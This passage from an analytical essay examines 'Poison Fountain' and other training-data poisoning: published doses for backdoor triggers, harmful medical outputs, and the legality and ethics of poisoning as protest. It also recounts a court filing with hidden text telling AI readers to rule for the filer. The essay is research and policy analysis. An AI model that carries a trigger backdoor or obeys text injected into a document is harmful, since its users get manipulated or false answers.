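Poison Fountain's code falls between the two. Nearly all of it is valid, like the altered code in *Train in Vain*, but much of it does the wrong thing. CoProtector's weak results when only part of the data was poisoned are a reason to doubt that scattered faults do much harm if most of the data is sound. Preventing a model from improving is also easier than making it worse. The models in these experiments were already competent before fine-tuning, and when the poisoning worked, they ended up roughly as capable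 as they had been at the start.

| Aim | Evidence | Stage poisoned | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents, or 0.00016% of tokens for the largest model | Worked at every size tested |
| Attacker's command after a trigger | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, depending on the trigger |
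| A chosen category for résumés with a signal | Hardt and colleagues | Training of a classifier | Under 100 of almost 30,000 résumés | Nearly perfect success |
| Harmful medical answers | *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* | Training on general text | 0.001% of tokens | Significantly greater risk of harm |
| No benefit from training on a code collection | Xiao and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 10% of programs with their method, 100% with CoProtector | No meaningful improvement in programming |
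| A worse model in general, through varied errors | No published test of Poison Fountain | Pretraining | Unknown | Unknown |

The amount of poisoned data needed rises steeply as the aim gets broader. The figures in the table can't be compared exactly, because the models, training stages and measures of success differ. The 10% figure for code applies to a small collection used for fine-tuning, and pretraining might need more or less. If the same share applied to a pretraining set of 36 trillion tokens, saboteurs would have to get 3.6 trillion tokens into it, or about two weeks of Poison Fountain's output at its target rate.

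### Poison Fountain and the models of 2026

No published study appears to have trained a model on Poison Fountain's output. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced and filtered the documents but did not train on them.

The leading AI models kept improving at programming throughout 2026, despite any poison their developers had collected. Poison may still have made the models slightly worse than they would have been with cleaner data. Only the developers could test this by training an otherwise identical model without the poison, and they have published no such comparison.

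Progress in 2026 is also weak evidence about Poison Fountain in particular. The project began in December 2025, and some of the year's models probably learned mostly from text collected before then. Progress doesn't prove that companies can recognise the poison, either. If very little of it reached them, which seems likely given the 14 documents found in Common Crawl, the models would have improved even without a defence. Better test scores can't rule out backdoors, since poisoned and clean models had nearly identical results in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

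Post-training probably protects models better against bad programming habits than against backdoors, because exercises that reward working code expose those habits. Errors that ordinary use rarely exposes, such as a wrong radius for the Earth, are the most likely to last, but for the same reason they do little damage to a model's overall performance.

Once developers know about a specific falsehood, they can train the model on accurate documents. Checking that the model then states the fact correctly may not be enough. *Misinformation Without Triggers* cites earlier research in which models corrected a false premise when asked about it directly but not when it was part of a larger task. Its own experiments therefore also test whether a corrected model makes the right decision when the decision depends on the fact. They compare this corrective training with an equal amount of ordinary training,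 because any further training might weaken a falsehood.

A direct test of Poison Fountain would be fairly cheap by the standards of AI research. Researchers could train several models with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens each, replacing 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text with documents from the feed, and train a matching set with genuine code and documentation in their place. The 1% dose would take about 96,000 documents. Comparing the models on programming exercises before and after the same post-training would show how much harm the poison did and how much of that harm post-training repaired. The result would not establish what happens in a model hundreds of times larger, but it would be the first measurement available to either side of the arguments on Reddit and Hacker News.

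## Whether data poisoning is lawful, and whether it is civil disobedience

In the Monash essay of April 2026, the sociologist Claire Tanner and two colleagues argue that data poisoning might be a justified form of protest. In the version in Stuff, they list harms including AI's use of natural resources, mass unemployment, child abuse and a loss of human creativity. They also describe white-collar workers who feel they have to use AI or be left behind.

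Poisoning has been compared with two kinds of protest. Rosa Parks openly broke a segregation law by refusing to give up a bus seat in Alabama. The police arrested her, and tens of thousands of Black residents then boycotted the buses for 13 months. Workers have also sabotaged their employers in secret, as when hotel staff put salt in the sugar bowls and left guests to drink salty coffee. Poisoning looks more like the salt, because the person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot is usually a customer.

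Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist, because people trust AI too much. They still conclude that history may prove some data poisoners to be "on the side of good", but do not say which ones. Five days after their essay appeared, eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026), an article for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, treated it as settled that poisoning is a form of civil disobedience.

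### Silverer, a poisoning tool backed by the police

Monash is also developing a poisoning tool, Silverer, with the Australian Federal Police. Silverer adds a subtle pattern to a photograph before the owner posts it online. People who make deepfakes often fine-tune a model on a few pictures of the victim, and a model trained on the altered pictures learns to reproduce the pattern instead of the person. The tool is still a prototype, and money confiscated from criminals pays for the research, according to Monash University's *Poisoned pixels*.

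In the Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, Commander Rob Nelson compares data-poisoning tools to speed bumps on an illegal drag-racing strip. He expects people to find ways around any single method but still urges the public to "consider poisoning images" that criminals might misuse.

A police force would be unlikely to recommend Silverer if it thought that altering your own photographs was a crime. But we can't infer much from this about whether Poison Fountain is legal, because Silverer protects a picture from somebody who wants to abuse it, while Poison Fountain is meant to damage the products of companies that may be acting lawfully.

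### American law and the uninvited crawler

Civil disobedience normally involves breaking a law, so whether poisoning qualifies depends partly on whether it is illegal. Suppose a site owner uses robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away, but one comes anyway and the owner's server gives it faulty code that human visitors never see.

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. The site owner has not done this, because the crawler contacted the owner's computer. People who feed falsehoods to a chatbot through their own accounts are probably safe from this charge too. Courts once let companies treat a breach of their terms of service as a kind of hacking, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). The Supreme Court ended that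 in 2021 with *Van Buren v. United States*, which limited the offence to entering parts of a computer that a person isn't entitled to enter.

Another part of the CFAA is more dangerous for a poisoner because it covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concluded that a poisoning attack would violate this provision on its face. Its example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Trolls taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

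The trolls who targeted Tay sent their messages to Microsoft's system, whereas the site owner only answers a request. The AI company chose to collect the page, keep it and train on it. This is a good argument but not a complete defence, since the owner of a website that infects visitors with a virus can't excuse it by pointing out that they asked for the page.

The owner would do better to argue that faulty text, unlike a virus, doesn't change how the visitor's computer works. The text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and even then the training program runs as intended. To convict the owner, a court would have to decide that a model is damaged when it learns a mistake from a document its developer selected.

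Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues had already raised this difficulty in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). They considered an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the dosages of a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought such an attack could plausibly violate the CFAA, but asked at what point a more open-ended system like Tay becomes damaged. A wrong dosage can be compared with the correct one, but it would be much harder to show that one website had damaged a general chatbot, which makes mistakes anyway.

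Intent might be easier to prove against Poison Fountain than against an ordinary site owner, because Futurism quoted the project as saying it wants to "inflict damage", and "damage" is the word the CFAA uses. The law also punishes attempts, so a poisoner could be guilty even if the poison had no effect on any model. A company that sued for compensation would usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

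*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) suggests that prosecutors could use wire fraud law where an attack on AI causes financial loss but falls outside the CFAA. Wire fraud law covers schemes to take money or property by deception, so it fits a firm that plants false claims to win customers from a rival better than a site owner who wants a crawler to go away. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, which should protect someone testing whether filters catch poisoned data but not someone who wants to cause damage.

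Companies could also try other civil claims. Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, list fraud, nuisance and libel among the possible remedies, but say the First Amendment's protection of speech limits them. They are right to be cautious, because Americans may generally publish the wrong radius for the Earth, and a false statement becomes unlawful mainly when it defames or defrauds someone. They wrote the article partly with ChatGPT and acknowledge that they may have missed earlier work as a result.

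Tanner and colleagues add that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. This is a risk for people who have accepted the terms, such as ChatGPT subscribers, but a site owner whose server responds to an unknown crawler may have no contract with the company.

### Britain, Australia and Germany

British law describes poisoning more closely than American law does. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair a program or the "reliability" of data. Recklessness can be enough in place of intent. The person need not have had a particular computer in mind, so Poison Fountain couldn't defend itself by saying it had not targeted any one company.

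A trial would probably depend on whether the act was unauthorised. A company that sends out a crawler consents to receiving web pages, but it may not consent to pages written to harm it. In 2006 the High Court in London heard the case of a teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails. It ruled that people who can receive email normally consent to receiving it, but that this consent doesn't extend to messages sent to disrupt their system. A prosecutor could apply the same reasoning to poisoned pages.

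The site owner could answer that the teenager bombarded a company with emails it had not asked for, while the crawler copied a page without invitation. That argument is strongest for an owner who has told crawlers to stay away, and weaker for one who hides links in a page to lead them to the poison.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes an unauthorised modification of data in a computer, while reckless about whether this will make data less reliable, faces up to ten years in prison. Adding data counts as modifying it. A person causes the modification if their conduct contributes substantially to it, so a site owner who publishes a poisoned page would not automatically be cleared because an AI company collected it. But a modification is not unauthorised merely because the person causing it had an ulterior purpose. The owner could argue that the company allowed its crawler to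 add whatever pages it found, and that a hostile motive for supplying one makes no difference.

*Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schöttner, 2026), a set of slides for a German university seminar, cites Germany's law on computer sabotage. The law covers people who transmit data in order to harm somebody, but only if they seriously disrupt data processing that is important to the victim. A prosecutor would struggle to prove serious disruption, given how little of Poison Fountain's output has turned up in public archives.

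None of these laws was written with crawlers and false pages in mind, and a court in any of the four countries could reasonably decide either way. An artist who alters her picture before posting it on her own website is in a much safer position, because she has changed only her own property and people can still see what she drew.

### The duty on AI companies and the lack of court cases

The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that might train on poisoned data but not the people who supply it. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire, must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Separate rules for general-purpose models require cybersecurity protection for the most powerful ones.

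The British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper warns in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* that fines under the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to banned uses of AI; the maximum for breaching the duty to guard against poisoning is €15 million or 3%. The firm also advises businesses that buy AI to insist on guarantees about the data, because a developer often has to retrain a poisoned model instead of patching it.

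Because of this duty, a European company whose hiring software was trained on poisoned data could not put all the blame on the poisoner, but the duty does not make poisoning legal.

By early December 2026, no prosecutor or company appeared to have brought a case against anyone for poisoning training data as a protest. In an August survey of American lawsuits over AI, Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) found that disputes over copyright and training data were still the largest category and that plaintiffs were increasingly suing organisations that use AI.

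The closest penalty was imposed on a man who, while suing a medical practice, hid text in a court filing that told any AI system reading it to rule in his favour. A Connecticut judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically, according to *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (Paganini, 2026). Unlike data poisoning, the hidden text was meant to influence how an AI system read one document and did not depend on a model being trained on it.

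The absence of cases is weak evidence that poisoning is lawful, because a company may find it cheaper to ignore the poison than to sue. To sue, it would first have to identify an anonymous poisoner, then show that particular pages had reached its training data and done harm. To prove this, it might have to reveal what else its crawlers had collected, while writers and publishers are suing AI companies over that collection.

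### Rawls's conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually intended to change a law or government policy. Rawls also expected protesters to accept the legal consequences, because this shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. Tanner and colleagues quote his remark that civil disobedience is "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system", but they do not assess whether poisoning meets his conditions.

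| Rawls's condition | Artist who cloaks her own work | Site owner who serves false data to crawlers | Poison Fountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | If she says so | If the owner announces it | The aims are public, but the operators are anonymous |
| Non-violent | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a faulty system injures someone |
| Conscientious | Often | Sometimes, though some owners only want lower costs | Apparently |
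| Contrary to law | Almost certainly not | Unsettled | Unsettled, with clearer evidence of intent |
| Aimed at law or policy | Rarely | Rarely | No |

The artist does not fit the definition, because she breaks no law. This doesn't count against her, since people need a special justification only for acts that would otherwise be wrong. *Self-Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (2024) compares cloaking to self-defence and notes that many artists lack the time, money or knowledge for a long court case. Thomson, an Australian lecturer in visual communication, calls poisoning a solution to an intrusion on the "fundamental moral rights of artists and users", and likens it to make-up that stops cameras from recognising protesters' faces.

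These comparisons suit Glaze better than Nightshade, which goes beyond defending a single portfolio because it affects every user of a model. Nightshade's defenders can answer that it affects only companies that train on the pictures without permission, since a company that asked first would never receive the altered picture. In a passage that Schöttner quotes, the researchers Laurynas Adomaitis and Rajvardhan Oak say that attacks meant to protect privacy are often responses to "prior misuse rather than unprovoked attacks".

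Most site owners who trap or mislead crawlers want them to leave, and aren't trying to change the law either. If what they do is lawful, it is closer to a boycott than to civil disobedience.

Poison Fountain has the most trouble meeting Rawls's requirement that civil disobedience be public. For Rawls, civil disobedience is a way of addressing fellow citizens and appealing to their sense of justice. The project does address people through its website, but not through the poisoned pages, which work only if no one recognises them. Rawls called secret lawbreaking on grounds of conscience "conscientious evasion" rather than civil disobedience, and his example was people who covertly broke the laws on returning escaped slaves. He did not think such acts were wrong merely because they were secret.

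Rawls was writing about governments, and poisoners act against companies, but this is a weak objection to applying his ideas to them. The Alabama boycott hit a privately owned bus company to protest segregation. Tanner and colleagues likewise write of AI companies that operate "with state approval". Somebody could poison data to protest a government's decision to let companies train on people's work without asking. Poison Fountain does not do this, because its anonymous member argued that laws could no longer stop AI.

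Rawls also thought that protesters should normally try legal means first. Opponents of data centres have had a lot of success that way, winning 40 of the 41 local votes in November. People who object to the use of their writing or pictures have fewer options. In 2024 an American court ruled in favour of a company that collected public pages without logging in, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) warns companies that they may still be liable if they collect data impermissibly. But a site owner who sues for trespass generally has to show that the crawler harmed the site, for instance by slowing it down.

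Even a successful claim might not reach the company that trained the model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that laws on trespass and hacking usually apply only to the party that collected the data, whereas copyright also applies to those who use it later. If a company trained its model on forum posts collected by Common Crawl, the forum's owner may therefore have no claim against the company except copyright, and the copyright in the posts probably belongs to the people who wrote them. Such an owner can more easily say that legal remedies have run out than Poison Fountain can.

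### Covert protest

Later philosophers have found Rawls's definition too narrow. Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), defines civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of the law that communicates a sincere objection and seeks lasting change. Protesters need not announce it in advance, because a warning would often let the authorities stop it. People who secretly free animals from a laboratory can still be engaging in civil disobedience if they soon admit what they did and explain why.

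A poisoner could meet this standard, for example by serving false data to crawlers for six months and then publishing a list of the pages with a signed explanation. The list would also let developers remove those pages. Poison Fountain publishes its reasons, but its members stay anonymous and it has not announced a plan to reveal where the poison went.

Brownlee also expects protesters to try to engage others in a moral dialogue. Poison Fountain's "war effort" has no stated terms for ending it, so it leaves little to discuss.

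Candice Delmas offers anonymous saboteurs a more promising defence. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that a serious enough injustice can justify uncivil lawbreaking, in which people act secretly, avoid punishment or destroy property. Her argument would cover people who smuggled slaves to freedom and some who leak government secrets.

On this view, secrecy alone doesn't make Poison Fountain wrong. But Delmas still expects people who resist, even with good motives, to respect the basic interests of others and avoid needless harm. So even if poisoning counts as uncivil disobedience, whether it is justified still depends on what it does to people who use AI.

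### False data as self-protection

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation* (2015) defends feeding false information to companies, whether or not it breaks a law. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. One of their examples is TrackMeNot, a browser extension Nissenbaum helped create, which sends random queries to search engines so that they can't tell which searches a person really made.

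Brunton and Nissenbaum think such tools are often justified because of the imbalance of power. People can't realistically avoid corporate data collection, don't know what will happen to their data and can't negotiate. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes how the journalist Kashmir Hill spent six miserable weeks trying to live without five technology giants, and the companies did not notice.

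They also consider the charge that obfuscation pollutes data. They argue that a company isn't entitled to accurate data merely because it collects it, and that critics have to show that other people have an important interest in the data being right.

This defence works well for the artist and for someone who uses Silverer, because the data concerns their own work or face and nobody else has much claim to an accurate copy. It works poorly for Poison Fountain. A fake search hides a real one, but a wrong radius for the Earth hides nothing about the person who supplied it and makes a fact that belongs to everybody harder to find.

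Work by Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, on "technologies of resistance" to AI implies a similar distinction. They say such tools are meant to restore control to people whose data companies collect or whose lives algorithms affect. A cloak gives an artist some control over her pictures, at least until somebody removes it, but it is hard to see who gains control when poisoned data makes a model write worse code.

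Site owners fall somewhere between. An owner who sends crawlers meaningless text withholds the real content, much as a blank page would. Sending believable falsehoods also puts false information into circulation. Filters remove nonsense more easily, but that should not matter to an owner who only wants to keep the real text out of a model, since believable errors are necessary only for damaging the model.

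Poisoning might also serve as a bargaining tool. MIT Technology Review described a proposal by Northwestern University researchers for the public to use its collective data as leverage, since technology companies' algorithms are worthless without enough good data. This can reasonably be compared to a strike, but strikers say what would bring them back to work. A group of illustrators could do the same by offering clean pictures to any company that paid for them. Poison Fountain can't bargain in this way because it has no terms to offer.

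### Harm to people who rely on AI

The users of a poisoned model may never discover why it misled them. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, contrasts poisoning with propaganda and deepfakes, which people have to see for themselves. A reader can judge a suspicious article by its source, but someone who gets the same falsehood in a chatbot's fluent answer months later may have no idea where it came from.

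Many of these users have done nothing to deserve it. Some have little choice, and Tanner and colleagues themselves describe workers who can't refuse AI. This makes the objection harder for them to answer, because poisoning is supposed to defend those workers, among others. If a manager insists on an AI coding tool and poisoning causes it to write a faulty program, the employee who used it will have to explain the fault.

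Defenders of poisoning can reply that strikes also hurt bystanders. A rail strike strands commuters who have no part in the dispute, but most people don't think every rail strike is wrong. They can also argue that AI companies share the blame, since the companies collected the data without permission and sold the result without checking it properly. Finally, they can argue that chatbots already make so many mistakes that a few more might teach people to be careful.

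The comparison with a strike only partly works. Commuters know that the train isn't coming and can take a bus, but someone given a plausible wrong answer doesn't know to look for another. The reply is therefore a much better defense of poison with obvious effects, like the cookie recipes served in place of graphics-card results, than of Poison Fountain's subtler errors. The companies' negligence doesn't excuse the poisoner either. If a restaurant never inspects its deliveries, a supplier who sends it bad meat is still responsible for the customers who fall ill.

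The danger is greatest in subjects where people act on what they are told. Schöttner's slides on resistance include medical images, for which 200 to 400 poisoned pictures were enough for an attack to succeed 65% to 85% of the time. Patients might reasonably want to keep their scans from technology companies, but they could do so by withholding the scans or making them unusable, without teaching a diagnostic system to miss somebody else's tumour.

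### Proportion and the chance of success

Poison Fountain's best excuse for putting users at risk is that it has probably harmed very few of them, since nobody has shown that its output changed a commercial model. But this also weakens the case for the project, because sabotage that has no effect can't prevent unemployment or extinction. If the project became effective enough to slow the industry, more people would receive bad answers.

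They could answer that poisoning might work without damaging any model. If companies fear bad data, they have to spend more on checking what they collect, and they may decide to buy data from publishers instead. Writers and artists could gain from this even if companies discarded every poisoned page. The argument is plausible, and it would suit the artist and the site owner too. But the money would go mainly to large publishers and sites like Reddit, which have something to license, and not to an illustrator with 50 pictures online. Such a threat also doesn't require subtle errors, because large quantities of obvious rubbish cost money to collect and remove as well.

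The risk of human extinction can justify poisoning training data only if there is evidence that poisoning reduces that risk, and Poison Fountain has offered none. To someone who believes AI might kill everyone, even a tiny chance of delaying it could seem to outweigh the harm from thousands of faulty programs. But that reasoning alone can justify almost anything, including the firebombing of Sam Altman's home.

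Openness would hinder some of the three kinds of poisoner much more than others. An artist loses little by writing beside her pictures that she has cloaked them, since the notice may keep companies away. A site owner can announce that crawlers will get nonsense, sign the notice, and ask for a law requiring companies to get permission before they train on a website. If a prosecutor then brought charges, the owner could defend the act in court, and this would be civil disobedience in something close to Rawls's sense. A public list of every site participating in Poison Fountain would defeat the project's purpose, since developers would use it to discard the poisoned data.
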